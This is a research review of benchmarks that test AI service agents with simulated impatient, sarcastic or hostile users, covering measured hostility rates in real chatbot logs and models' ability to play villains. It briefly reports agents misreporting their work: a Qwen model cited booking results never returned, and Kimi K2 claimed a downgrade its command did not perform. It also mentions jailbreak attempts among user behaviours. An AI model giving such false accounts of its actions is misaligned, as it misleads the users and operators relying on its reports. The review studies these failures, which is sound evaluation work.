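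The larger Qwen model also sometimes reported results that the booking system had never returned. It did this 0.33 times per MultiWOZ conversation with ordinary users and 0.57 times with impatient ones. The rate was higher still with off-topic users (about 1.0) and users who asked for impossible services (about 1.1), so anger was not the main trigger.

The largest known reaction to anger is that agents hand the customer over to a human more often, which the success rates do not show. τ-bench normally allows these handovers. In an early trial with 240 conversations per condition, GPT-4.1-mini handed over 17 times with ordinary users and 87 times with impatient ones. GLM-4.5 went from 16 to 54, and DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 from 27 to 75. Shim and colleagues removed the option from the main experiment, along with the eight tasks where a handover was the right answer, so that the results would also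 apply to services with no staff available.

That is a reasonable choice for measuring how many bookings an agent completes. But a company may well want an angry customer to reach a person. An agent that hands over more angry customers than calm ones may be showing some sensitivity to their mood, or it may just be giving up when a conversation goes badly. GPT-4.1-mini made 58 handovers when users who were not designed to be angry asked for services it couldn't provide.

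### Who meets the most anger

In this simulator, failure and delay make users angry, so weaker agents face angrier users. GPT-4.1-mini completes about 93% of the MultiWOZ tasks with ordinary users, and its two-point drop when users can become angry may partly reflect how seldom it angered them. Its τ-bench result is better evidence of robustness, because it completed fewer than half of those tasks and so probably angered users often, yet its completion rate barely fell.

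This imbalance may be a strength of the test for a company, since bad service does make people angry. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure how well agents deal with angry people, because a slow booking agent loses points for being slow and then loses more for the anger that follows. A fair comparison would require counting the outbursts each agent faced or giving every agent the same number.

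In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made their simulated users escalate on a schedule. The users talk to a chatbot about ethically sensitive situations, such as wrongdoing they want to justify. A language model derived their personas from 298 existing dialogues. The schedule is based on the current turn *t* divided by the total number of turns *T*. In the first fifth of the conversation, the user brings up the situation with some detachment. By the third fifth, the user expresses blame, disdain or frustration, and in the fourth, the user challenges the chatbot directly. Deng and colleagues added the schedule because some users in pilot runs turned hostile immediately and others stayed emotionally flat.

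Every chatbot then faces the same planned pressure, but none can calm the user by responding well. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they were not trying to copy real users exactly, only to test chatbots with input they could control. This makes their work a stress test, which can reveal faults such as rigid moralising or sympathy that weakens ethical guidance, but does not estimate how often real users would encounter them.

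They also report that breakdowns become more likely as the user escalates. This is hard to interpret because the schedule makes the user angrier as the conversation gets longer, and a chatbot may become repetitive after many turns even if the user stays calm. A second set of simulated users who talk for just as long without escalating would help separate the effect of anger from the effect of length.

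Shim and colleagues aimed for realism and asked nine annotators to judge it. The annotators compared pairs of conversations, one from the new simulator and one from the simpler prompted version, and chose the one whose difficult behaviour seemed more realistic and human-like. For impatience, they chose the new simulator in 83.3% of comparisons. Both conversations in each pair were simulated, though, so the result shows only that one simulator looked more human than the other, and it might still look quite unlike a real customer.

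An agent can also get better at dealing with one particular simulator. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3b, on successful MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative users. It completed 91.6% of tasks with cooperative users and 85.1% with impatient ones. A second copy was trained on the same number of conversations, of which 15% had impatient users and 45% had other difficult ones. It reached 93.5% and 89.6%, which narrowed the gap from 6.5 points to 3.9. The second copy may have learned something general about frustrated customers, or only how GPT-4.1-mini writes abuse, threats and demands to hurry. Testing it on another simulator would help show which.

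### Steering a simulator through its activations

A language model given a persona in its prompt can still drift back towards politeness. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, He, Kumar and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with the company Collinear AI, describe TraitBasis, a method that changes the model more directly. It works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer while processing text.

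To find the direction for impatience, He and colleagues take four pairs of conversations. The two members of a pair have the same prompt and intent, but one has a more impatient response. They run each conversation through the model and average its activations over all the tokens, the small pieces into which the model divides text. If the averages at a given layer are *P*ᵢ⁺ for the impatient member of pair *i* and *P*ᵢ⁻ for the other, the trait vector is

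*v* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*P*ᵢ⁺ − *P*ᵢ⁻), with *n* = 4.

Whatever the two members have in common, such as the topic, largely cancels out in the subtraction. When the model later plays a customer, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at that layer:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*.

A larger *α* makes the customer more impatient. The model needs no further training. For each trait, five annotators chose the layer whose conversations showed it most clearly. He and colleagues made vectors for scepticism, confusion and incoherence in the same way, and they can add vectors together to produce, for example, an impatient sceptic.

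They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and used it as the customer in τ-Trait, an extension of τ-bench that keeps the airline and retail domains and adds 35 new tasks in telecom and telehealth. The table shows the percentage change in each agent's success when the simulated customer has the trait. These seem to be relative changes, so a fall from 60% to 30% would appear as −50.

| Domain | Agent | Impatient | Confused | Sceptical | Incoherent | Average |
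|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GLM-4.5 | −12.8 | −16.9 | −11.0 | −12.2 | −13.2 |
| Airline | GPT-4o | −4.4 | −5.0 | −6.7 | −6.7 | −5.7 |
| Airline | Kimi K2 | −6.2 | −9.5 | −11.8 | −7.1 | −8.7 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | −22.5 | −19.2 | −22.5 | −17.5 | −20.4 |
| Retail | GLM-4.5 | −2.6 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | −25.9 | −34.2 | −29.2 | −22.9 | −28.1 |
| Retail | Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −45.7 | −21.9 | −21.4 | −30.0 |
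| Retail | GPT-5 | −62.6 | −44.1 | −23.3 | −28.3 | −39.6 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GLM-4.5 | −3.9 | −16.8 | +0.8 | −2.3 | −5.5 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-4o | −16.9 | −14.0 | −11.5 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Telecom and telehealth | Kimi K2 | −14.7 | −18.1 | −11.4 | −4.5 | −12.2 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-5 | −11.5 | −30.0 | −24.5 | −13.5 | −19.9 |

He and colleagues report an average drop of 4% to 20% in their abstract, but the averages in this table range from 2.1% to 39.6%. GPT-5, the newest of the four agents, has the largest average drop in every domain. Its worst result is with impatient retail customers, but in telecom and telehealth, impatience lowered its performance the least of the four traits.

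Averaged over the twelve rows, confusion lowered success the most, by 21.6%, followed by impatience at 17.9%, scepticism at 14.4% and incoherence at 12.1%. As in the Seoul experiments, a customer who was hard to follow could do more harm than an impatient one.

Some of the smaller drops may be noise. Each figure for telecom and telehealth comes from 35 tasks run three times. If an agent succeeds about half the time, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points. A relative drop of 10% would be only five points. Changing the model that plays the customer can change the score just as much. GPT-4o completed 44% of telecom tasks with no trait added when another copy of GPT-4o played the customer, and 55% when Llama-3.1-8B did.

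Steering can also change more than the customer's tone. In one example, a passenger asks the agent, Kimi K2, to downgrade five business-class bookings to economy. The ordinary customer confirms the agent's list of five bookings, and the agent completes the task. The customer steered towards scepticism asks why it should give any details, provides its user number and then balks at listing its bookings. The agent says that one booking is now in economy, although its command still specified business class, and the customer leaves. He and colleagues point out that such customers will provide the missing information if the agent persists.

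Shim and colleagues' tracker would have treated the missing details as a fault in the simulation and supplied them. In τ-Trait, the agent has to get them itself, which arguably brings the test closer to social understanding, because a perceptive employee would notice the distrust and look up the bookings with the user number. But part of the failure here was an ordinary command error, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two problems.

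He and colleagues also asked people to compare TraitBasis with other ways of simulating a customer. Based on their ratings, a TraitBasis conversation had about a 63% chance of being judged more realistic than one from a prompted persona. The raters judged that the trait faded in 94.3% of the prompted conversations but only 22.9% of the TraitBasis ones, and that it grew stronger in over half of the TraitBasis ones. This supports the suspicion that a prompted persona tends to become agreeable again.

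GPT-4.1 played the prompted customers and Llama-3.1-8B played the steered ones, so the difference between the two groups could partly come from the models. The trait also faded in 62.6% of conversations when He and colleagues applied TraitBasis to another small model, Qwen3-8B. As in the Seoul study, nobody compared the simulated customers with real ones.

### Personas that are difficult in several ways at once

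Broader testing tools often combine rudeness with other problems in the same persona. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) used GPT-4o to invent "challenging" users from a list of suggestions that included impoliteness, impatience and sarcasm, but also vagueness, contradictory answers, trouble with the language and frequent changes of goal. One result was "Ava the Sarcastic Traveler", who mocks the chatbot and hides her requests in jokes.

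Mayr and colleagues tested two systems in sets of ten conversations. A second GPT-4o prompt counted breakdowns, meaning replies that make it hard for the user to carry on. With an assistant that helps people set goals, standard users produced 4.2 breakdowns per set and challenging users produced 30.8. With AutoTOD, a booking assistant for Cambridge, the count rose only from 22.6 to 25.2. The challenging conversations were also longer, so the rate works out to about 0.25 breakdowns per reply for standard users and 0.23 for challenging ones. On average, AutoTOD crashed in four of ten conversations with challenging users and 1.6 of ten with standard users, because its underlying model produced output in an invalid format.

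Part of Ava's conversation with AutoTOD shows why such failures are hard to attribute to sarcasm. After the assistant has praised three restaurants as memorable, she replies, "Memorable for being forgettable, a true skill indeed! Reservation?" AutoTOD correctly interprets this as a request to book. She then plainly states the restaurant, day, time and number of people. The assistant asks for the time in another format, loses track of what she is booking, and finally fails to find a restaurant it had recommended in its database. Mayr and colleagues leave the question of which persona features cause breakdowns to future work.

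Using a model as judge adds further uncertainty. The GPT-4o breakdown detector was wrong about a third of the time on English dialogues that people had already labelled. He and colleagues found a more worrying problem when they asked judges to name the two traits in a combined persona. People named both correctly more often for TraitBasis personas (62.5%) than for prompted ones (37.9%), but Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did better on the prompted personas (70.4%) than on TraitBasis (21.7%). They suspect that Claude rewarded the prompted personas for using obvious keywords. A model judge may therefore favour the sort of hostility that another model can easily write.

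The customer-support test in PayPal's *AgentWorld* shows how little a single judged conversation can establish. An agent running on GPT-5.2 handled up to five tasks for each of four customers: impatient, aggressive, anxious and analytical. A model judge, using a pass mark of 0.70, passed 17 of the 19 conversations. The two that failed, with scores of 0.685 and 0.678, involved an impatient and an aggressive customer asking for their latest transactions. From these results, *AgentWorld* concludes that a customer's personality predicts whether the judge will fail the conversation.

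But each combination of task and customer had only one judged conversation, and both failures were close to the pass mark. When the team repeated the impatient customer's request 16 times and checked only whether the agent reached the goal, it succeeded every time. A stronger model played the customer in the repeats, so they were not exact copies. On another task, paying outstanding bills, the conversation with the impatient customer scored higher, at 0.906 against 0.761 for the anxious one. The impatient customer got to the point and the agent finished in three steps, whereas the anxious customer's questions used up all 15.

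### Changing only the wording

In all of these experiments, the hostile user differs from the ordinary one in more than tone. It may prolong the conversation, withhold a fact or leave early, and once the agent has answered the first insult, the two conversations no longer match. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter has to keep the content the same.

He and colleagues came closer to this with the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model sends the right commands to software. They had a steered model rephrase the user's requests in 200 multi-turn tasks while preserving the original intent. With impatient wording, GPT-4o's score fell by 40.7% and Kimi K2's by 48.3%. The drops were larger with sceptical wording (64.4% and 80.0%) and confused wording (67.8% and 70.0%). These drops are much larger than most of those in τ-Trait, even though the user could no longer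 get angrier or walk out.

Missing or blurred details, as well as tone, could have caused drops this large. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote the new versions and may have left out or blurred some details, which is hard to avoid when making a request confused or incoherent. If a request no longer states the right date, even an agent that understands the speaker perfectly will send the wrong command.

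A neutral paraphrase would help to check this. The same model rewrites each request twice, once in a hostile tone and once in a neutral one, and the agent answers all three versions. If its accuracy is *a*₀ on the original, *a*ₙ on the neutral rewrite and *a*ₕ on the hostile rewrite, the total loss splits into two parts:

*a*₀ − *a*ₕ = (*a*₀ − *a*ₙ) + (*a*ₙ − *a*ₕ).

The first part is the drop in performance from rewriting, and the second is the further drop when the rewrite is hostile. The second part includes the effect of any facts that the model leaves out only when it writes angrily, so people also need to check that the hostile versions ask for the same thing.

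Dokme and colleagues used such a control with their emotional maths problems, and tone lowered accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The function-calling drops are much larger, but multi-turn tasks magnify small losses. Suppose an agent must get all five turns of a task right, and its accuracy per turn falls from 90% to 80%. Its success rate on whole tasks would fall from 0.9⁵, or 59%, to 0.8⁵, or 33%, a relative drop of about 44%. A modest effect of tone on each turn could therefore produce the result for impatience even if no facts were lost. An 80% drop would be harder to explain this way.

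Experiments on politeness do little to predict how much a rude user will change an agent's performance, or even in which direction. Threats lowered one model's score in *Mind Your Tone* and slightly raised another's, so if one agent does worse with a rude user, the cause may be a quirk of that model.

A live conversation needs a different control, because the tone of one message affects everything that follows. The Seoul simulator would make this fairly easy, since its anger comes from separate prompts. Whenever a trigger would produce an outburst, a control user could instead send a calm message of the same length, such as a remark that it is still waiting. If success fell just as much, the extra turns, not the hostility, would explain the drop. A second control could rewrite the later messages in a neutral tone instead of a sarcastic one, to test whether the rewriting itself causes errors.

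These controls would isolate the effect of anger, but the agent still wouldn't need to understand it unless the right action depended on what the user was angry about. Two customers might give the same details and both snap, "Is this really the best you can do?" One has waited a long time for the agent to find a suitable hotel and wants it booked quickly, while the other has been offered the wrong hotel and wants a different one. An agent that apologised and booked the room both times would fail the second customer.

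## Records of how often and how people are hostile in real conversations

When a test mixes friendly and hostile users, the overall score depends on how many of each it includes. DialogBench states that unfriendly talk is common among people. Measured rates in records of real conversations range from below 1% to above 25%, largely because researchers counted different things.

### Hostility towards chatbots

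Much of the evidence comes from large public collections of chatbot conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they wrote. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that users of five chatbots had posted online. A third collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where people try out and compare language models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched its English conversations for mistreatment of the assistant. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) studied three older systems, including CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers.

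| Study | Conversations | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 million with ChatGPT, 2023–24 | Toxic text of any kind, according to at least one of two automatic detectors | 10.46% of user messages |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same | Toxic text, according to OpenAI's detector alone | 6.05% of user messages |
| Yan and colleagues | 142,808 with five chatbots, 2023–25 | Toxic text, according to OpenAI's detector | 2.9% of user messages |
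| Zeng and colleagues | 777,453 in English with 25 models, 2023 | Toxic text, according to OpenAI's detector | 3.65% of user messages |
| Zeng and colleagues | The same | Mistreatment of the assistant, corrected for false alarms | 0.90% of user messages |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | All those with CarbonBot, 2019–20 | Anything from impoliteness to incitement to hatred, according to human annotators | 6.7% of annotators' labels |

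OpenAI's detector flags messages for their content, whether or not the user is attacking anyone. In WildChat, 88.51% of the user messages it flagged were sexual, so only about 0.7% of all user messages were flagged for something else. Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that the detector had flagged for harassment or hate but their own search had missed. Only 8.1% of them attacked the assistant. Most of the others asked it to produce something offensive, such as a racist joke. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that detectors built for social media also perform poorly on real questions to a chatbot, which differ a good deal from toxic posts.

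To find hostility aimed at the assistant, Zeng and colleagues wrote lists of word patterns for eight categories, including insults, threats, demands for sexual content and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its rules). These patterns and the detector's harassment and hate flags together picked out 3.00% of user messages. The researchers then used a language model to check samples of the flagged messages. Only 30% of those flagged as insults were insults, and only 11.5% of those flagged for profanity were abusive. Correcting for these false alarms gave the figure of 0.90%.

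Most of that figure is jailbreaks and sexual demands rather than anger. By the same correction, jailbreaks make up 0.35% of user messages and sexual demands 0.32%. Insults, threats, abusive swearing and everything else make up the remaining little over 0.2%, or about one message in 400.

The true rate could be much higher, because the search may have missed many cases. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four that should have counted. If those 29 were typical, mistreatment would affect more than a tenth of all messages. The sample is far too small to establish that and may not have been random, but it means 0.90% is not an upper limit.

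CarbonBot's rate may be higher because its annotators counted messages that were merely impolite, and because a bot that tries to sell something may irritate people more than one that answers questions. The other two systems in ConvAbuse were a social bot for Amazon's Alexa and a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. Their rates were 27.2% and 21.2%, but Cercas Curry and colleagues deliberately picked many conversations that contained offensive words, so these are not estimates of how often abuse occurs.

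ConvAbuse is more useful for showing what the abuse was like. Users aimed 92% of it at the system, and the largest categories were sexual harassment (about 40%), sexism (19%) and attacks on the system's intelligence (12%). With companion chatbots, too, *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that users were far more likely than the bots to write something harmful first. The unfriendly personas in dialogue tests are typically sarcastic, quarrelsome or impatient, and show almost none of this kind of abuse. That gap should probably concern a company with a voice assistant, though a shop might reasonably ignore it.

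Rates also vary with the system. In ShareChat, OpenAI's detector flagged 1.3% of user messages to Perplexity, a search service, and 4.0% of those to Grok. Across 24 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of conversations containing harassment by the user ranged from 0.54% to 7.21%. Much of this difference was present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly in the users they attract. A company therefore can't simply use another service's figure to estimate how many of its own users are hostile.

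### Sarcasm and attacks between people

People are sarcastic in about 12% of their posts in online debate forums, according to a common estimate. Oraby, Harrison and colleagues cite this figure in *Creating and Characterizing a Diverse Corpus of Sarcasm in Dialogue* (2017), taking it from an earlier study in which annotators labelled about 20,000 posts. They also cite work by Raymond Gibbs, who recorded 62 conversations between friends and found sarcasm in 8% of turns. People go to debate forums to argue, yet the rate there is only 1.5 times the rate among friends, so sarcasm is evidently a poor measure of hostility.

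The rate of sarcasm also depends on how many annotators must agree, since people often disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic. In their own collection, Oraby and colleagues filtered out posts unlikely to be sarcastic, then showed each of the remaining 11,040 to nine annotators. About 20% counted as sarcastic if six of the nine had to say so, and up to 31% if five were enough.

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) examined how quarrels develop, which counts of single posts cannot show. It compared discussions between Wikipedia editors that began politely but later turned into personal attacks with discussions that stayed civil. Those that turned hostile more often opened with direct questions or sentences beginning with "you", while those that stayed civil more often opened with thanks or greetings. None of these signs is hostile in itself, so a detector of toxic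 words would miss them.

Private messages are harder to study. Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025), in *REALTALK*, recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25, and each exchanged messages with two partners over 16 to 21 days. The researchers compared these conversations with LoCoMo, a collection of similarly long dialogues that language models wrote. They measured how varied a speaker's emotions were with the formula

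*D* = −Σ *p*ₓ log₂ *p*ₓ,

where *p*ₓ is the share of the speaker's messages that express emotion *x*. A speaker who is cheerful in every message scores 0, and one who is cheerful in half and annoyed in half scores 1. The real speakers had more varied emotions than the machine-written ones, who also showed more empathy. People also differed more from one another.

REALTALK cannot show how often people are hostile, because its participants were told to chat like friends. It does support the complaint that machine-written dialogue is too warm, since the model's speakers were more empathetic than even people who were trying to be friendly. But the comparison is small, and the scoring was automatic, with a language model rating empathy and a program trained on Twitter posts identifying emotions.

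### Why nobody can pool these rates

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they have different denominators and measure different things, including toxic content, abuse of the listener, mild rudeness and sarcasm. None of the studies provides the share of users who are hostile, which a test builder needs.

The share of hostile messages is a poor substitute. Suppose that 1% of messages are hostile and that they occur independently of one another. The share of twelve-message conversations with at least one hostile message would then be

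1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

Hostile messages cluster. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the odds that the word patterns would flag a message were about 27 times higher if they had flagged the user's previous one. The share of affected conversations is therefore lower than 11%, and the share of hostile users could be even lower if the same people were hostile in several conversations. Zeng and colleagues could not count hostile users because the collection has no user identifiers.

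Each source also leaves out something that matters for judging hostility:

- Written logs have no tone of voice. ConvAbuse includes spoken conversations with the Alexa bot, but only as automatic transcripts with recognition errors. A reader of such a transcript could not hear whether "lovely" was sincere.
- Forum posts and chatbot logs rarely show what the speakers already know about each other. Even in REALTALK, the record covers three weeks at most.
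- ShareChat contains only what users chose to publish. People may keep an embarrassing outburst private, or share a funny one. Forum collections can lack posts that the writer or a moderator deleted, and moderators tend to delete the worst.
- Users of WildChat and CarbonBot knew that somebody was recording them, which may have made some of them more polite.
- Someone who closes the window in disgust leaves no insult behind.

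None of these collections consists of complaints to a shop or an airline, the setting that τ-bench and its successors simulate. People who ask a free chatbot for a story have less reason to be angry than people who have been refused a refund, so the low rates of hostility in chatbot logs are weak evidence that angry customers are rare.

### Forms of hostility that a one-line persona misses

Many real users start out calm, whereas a persona that only tells a model to be rude is likely to produce a speaker who is rude from the first line. In LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with at least twelve user messages, the word patterns for insults, threats and similar hostility matched 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. This rise is consistent with frustration building up, but most of the matches for swearing were false alarms, so part of it could come from stories or role-play that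 became cruder as they went on. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were most common in the first message, which suggests that users had prepared them in advance.

Real hostility often has a cause in the conversation. Zeng and colleagues found that the word patterns matched 3.16% of user messages that directly followed an apology from the assistant, and 1.66% of the others. After they controlled for refusals, message length and position in the conversation, the odds of a match were still 56% higher following an apology. This fell to 25% when they also controlled for hostility in the user's previous message. The apologies may not have caused the anger, since a difficult request can lead to both. But more than half of the genuine apologies offered nothing else, which would annoy many people. These findings fit the design of the Seoul simulator, in which failures and delays provoke outbursts.

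Dissatisfied users are not necessarily abusive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' messages in exchanges with negative feedback were slightly more toxic than a random sample in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but not significantly different in WildChat. A simulator in which every failed booking may lead to threats would probably exaggerate how openly people express anger when they are disappointed.

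The same person can also be hostile in one setting and civil in another. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots hold 553 conversations with people who had posted toxic comments online. Some users insulted or tried to manipulate the bot, but many discussed their behaviour with it and thanked it for its suggestions. Lee and colleagues likewise found that some participants changed their emotional style from one partner to the other. A persona usually describes hostility as a fixed trait, so it leaves out the circumstances that cause it.

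Models and annotators both find veiled rudeness harder to deal with than open insults. One user in ConvAbuse told a bot, "but i think you should quit your job", which contains no offensive word. About 16% of the abuse in ConvAbuse was implicit, but that figure is uncertain because the annotators' agreement on whether abuse was explicit or implicit was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one Twitter collection that Cercas Curry and colleagues used for comparison, 89% of the abuse was implicit. A persona told to be "offensive" will tend to produce explicit abuse.

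Some stock phrases are also unreliable signs of sarcasm. In the debate forums, annotators judged 87% of the posts containing "oh wait" to be sarcastic, but only 44% of those with "wow" and 30% of those with "really?". A system that learned from simulated customers to treat "wow" as sarcastic would be wrong about more than half of the posts containing it. Oraby and colleagues collected sincere and sarcastic uses of the same phrases so that a program could not rely on the phrase alone.

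Teasing between friends is the hardest form to produce from a short instruction. Gibbs counted joking among friends as a separate form of irony. If someone asks to borrow a kettle and a friend answers, "Sure, I hear you're great with kettles", the remark may be affectionate if both remember a kettle that got lost. A stranger could mean the same words as an insult. To test for this, a builder has to write the shared history into the dialogue, because an instruction like "be sarcastic" doesn't include any.

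### How test builders choose the share of difficult users

Some test builders assert how common a type of user is. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) test customer-service agents with five personas and give an impatient business customer about twice as many tasks as any other persona. They say that this reflects "the natural frequency of user archetypes" in company support, but cite no data. The published counts are also hard to interpret because they add up to 201 tasks, while the benchmark has 315. Of those 201, the impatient customer has 69 (34%) and the persona labelled "hard" has 31 (15%).

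The "hard" customer is not hostile either. In one description this customer is suspicious and demands proof, but in a fuller one the same customer is nervous and apologetic. Rana and colleagues call their personas "relatively benign" and plan to add hostile ones. The "hard" customer had the lowest average task score of the five personas, 43.0%, compared with 55.4% for the impatient customer, so changing the mix of personas would change the overall result. Determining the right mix would require records from real support desks.

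Other test builders have started to measure how real users behave. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that fix software bugs, bases its simulated developers on 20,859 sessions with a company's coding assistant. A language model labelled each user message by how clearly it described the problem and whether its explanation was correct, mistaken or missing. Among the 13,530 sessions in which code changed, 53% opened with a clear description and no explanation, and 23% with a vague description and no explanation. Only 19% opened with a clear description and a correct explanation, which Wu and colleagues say most existing tests assume users provide. Fewer than 2% opened with a wrong explanation that the user would stubbornly defend.

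UserSWE also measured how users change from one message to the next, and its simulator draws a sequence of personas with matching probabilities. A user might start out vague and become precise in the third message. The same method would work well for hostility because it could reproduce a gradual build-up. But UserSWE did not record tone, so a developer who swears at the assistant while describing the bug precisely counts as clear.

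Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, come closer to measuring hostility. They estimated how polite, fluent and varied in vocabulary WildChat users were when replying to a substantial answer, and used these estimates to sample writing styles for their simulated users. They also matched how often users ask for clarification, rephrase a request or correct the assistant. However, they set the simulated users' tolerance for imperfect answers, the trait closest to impatience, by hand. Their politeness figures also reflect anything unusual about WildChat's users.

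### How the share can reverse a ranking

Suppose that system A succeeds with 92% of friendly users and 60% of hostile ones, while system B succeeds with 88% and 80%. If a fraction *h* of users are hostile, the overall success rate is

*S* = (1 − *h*) × (success with friendly users) + *h* × (success with hostile users).

| Share of hostile users | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.4% | 85.6% | B, by 3.2 points |
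| 3% | 91.0% | 87.8% | A, by about 3.3 points |

Only the mix of users has changed. The two systems score the same when 92 − 32*h* = 88 − 8*h*, where *h* is the share of users who are hostile. This gives *h* = 1/6, or about 17%. To choose between the systems, a company therefore only needs to know whether more or fewer than about one in six of its users are hostile.

The calculation assumes that both systems face the same share of hostile users, which may be false if a system's replies make people angry. If 20% of A's users became hostile but only 5% of B's did, A would succeed 85.6% of the time and B 87.6%. B would then be the better choice, even though the average of the two shares is below one in six. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of messages following a model's reply that contained harassment ranged from 0.34% to 2.26% across models. Part of that range comes from differences in who uses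 each model, so it doesn't show how much the replies matter.

Testing with a larger share of hostile users than a service really has is still justified for several purposes, most obviously precision. A test of 1,000 conversations with 3% hostile users contains only 30 hostile conversations. If a system succeeds in 60% of them, the standard error of that rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a fair result from a poor one. With 300 hostile conversations out of 1,000, the standard error falls to under 3 points. The tester can then weight the results back to a 3% share. For system A, using the larger hostile share and then weighting the results raises the standard error of the overall score only from about 0.9 to 1.0 points.

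Extra tests are also justified for rare kinds of users when failing them can cause serious harm. An agent that cancels the wrong flight for one angry passenger in a thousand may do more harm than one that often forgets to say goodbye. A stress test can even use only hostile users.

Oversampling hostile users misleads readers when a builder publishes only the combined score. A customer-service test with 30% hostile users and a single success rate would lead most companies to buy system B, including those for which system A works better. If the builder published separate success rates for friendly and hostile users, each company could weight them by its own share of hostile users, or try several shares if it has no records.

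## Tests of whether language models can play hostile people

Even a test with a realistic share of hostile users will give misleading results if the model can't play them convincingly. Language models tend to write friendly speakers, as Ou and colleagues found with GPT-4. When asked to play unpleasant people, models seem to manage open rudeness better than selfishness or deceit, and some become polite again as the conversation goes on.

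### Moral RolePlay

In Moral RolePlay, a test from Tencent, language models play characters from fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, took scenes from an existing collection and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character personality traits and one of four moral levels. The levels are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*; flawed but good people; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily meaning harm; and villains, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon. Villains made up only 2.6% of the collection, so the researchers built a test of 800 characters, 200 per level.

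The tested model gets a description of the character and the scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A second language model reads the result, lists every lapse in character and rates its severity from 1 to 5. The character's score is

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *D*ₘ is the highest single rating and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances to slip in a long dialogue.

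In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of a suspicious king. The model GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, and the judge found one lapse by Maeve, of severity 4. Her score was 5 − 2 − 0.4, or 2.6, plus the bonus for turns. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. The judge found two lapses by its Maeve, giving away a valuable secret (severity 5) and snarling (severity 3), so her score was 0.5 plus the bonus. Yi and colleagues often saw models produce superficial aggression when asked for subtle malice. They suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain hostility.

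The table shows mean scores across 18 models and model settings, and the number of positive and negative traits among the characters at each level.

| Moral level | Mean score | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | 869 | 2 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 521 | 89 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 81 | 514 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 34 | 934 |

The total fall of 0.59 is modest. One extra lapse of the mildest kind lowers a character's score by 0.5, and four fewer turns lower it by 0.6, so a difference in how much heroes and villains talk could explain part of the fall.

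Almost three quarters of the fall in score comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Yi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness and so suppresses self-serving behaviour. The characters' traits fit that explanation, since only 6 of the flawed-but-good characters are manipulative, compared with 135 of the egoists and 154 of the villains. Villains have nearly twice as many negative traits as egoists, but models score almost the same on both. Once a character is selfish and manipulative, a wish to hurt people seems to make it only slightly harder to play.

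Some of the villains that models played best are openly aggressive. The five with the smallest penalties include Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, who is violent and impulsive, and two characters whose traits include "sarcastic". Five characters are only anecdotal evidence, but they resemble the usual unfriendly persona in a dialogue test more than Maeve does.

The pattern did not depend on how the prompt addressed the model. Villains averaged 2.61 when the model was told it was the character and 2.60 when it was told to play the character. For the seven models that can answer with or without reasoning first, reasoning left the score for paragons at 3.23 and lowered the score for villains from 2.59 to 2.57. That drop is too small to show that reasoning does harm, but there is no sign that reasoning helps.

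Yi and colleagues also conclude that models with strong safety training have the most trouble playing villains, and point to the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first place in Chatbot Arena but ranked 14th of 18 at playing villains. However, the study did not measure how much safety training each model had, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max had the two lowest villain scores.

### Whether the judge can recognise a good villain

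A model judge may have the same weakness that the test is meant to find. Manipulative characters often pretend to be kind, and a judge that took the kindness at face value would count it as a lapse in character, so some good portrayals of villains would get low scores. This can be checked with the original dialogue from the books, which the collection includes. If the judge also scored the novelists' own villains lower than their heroes, the low scores would be at least partly due to the judge.

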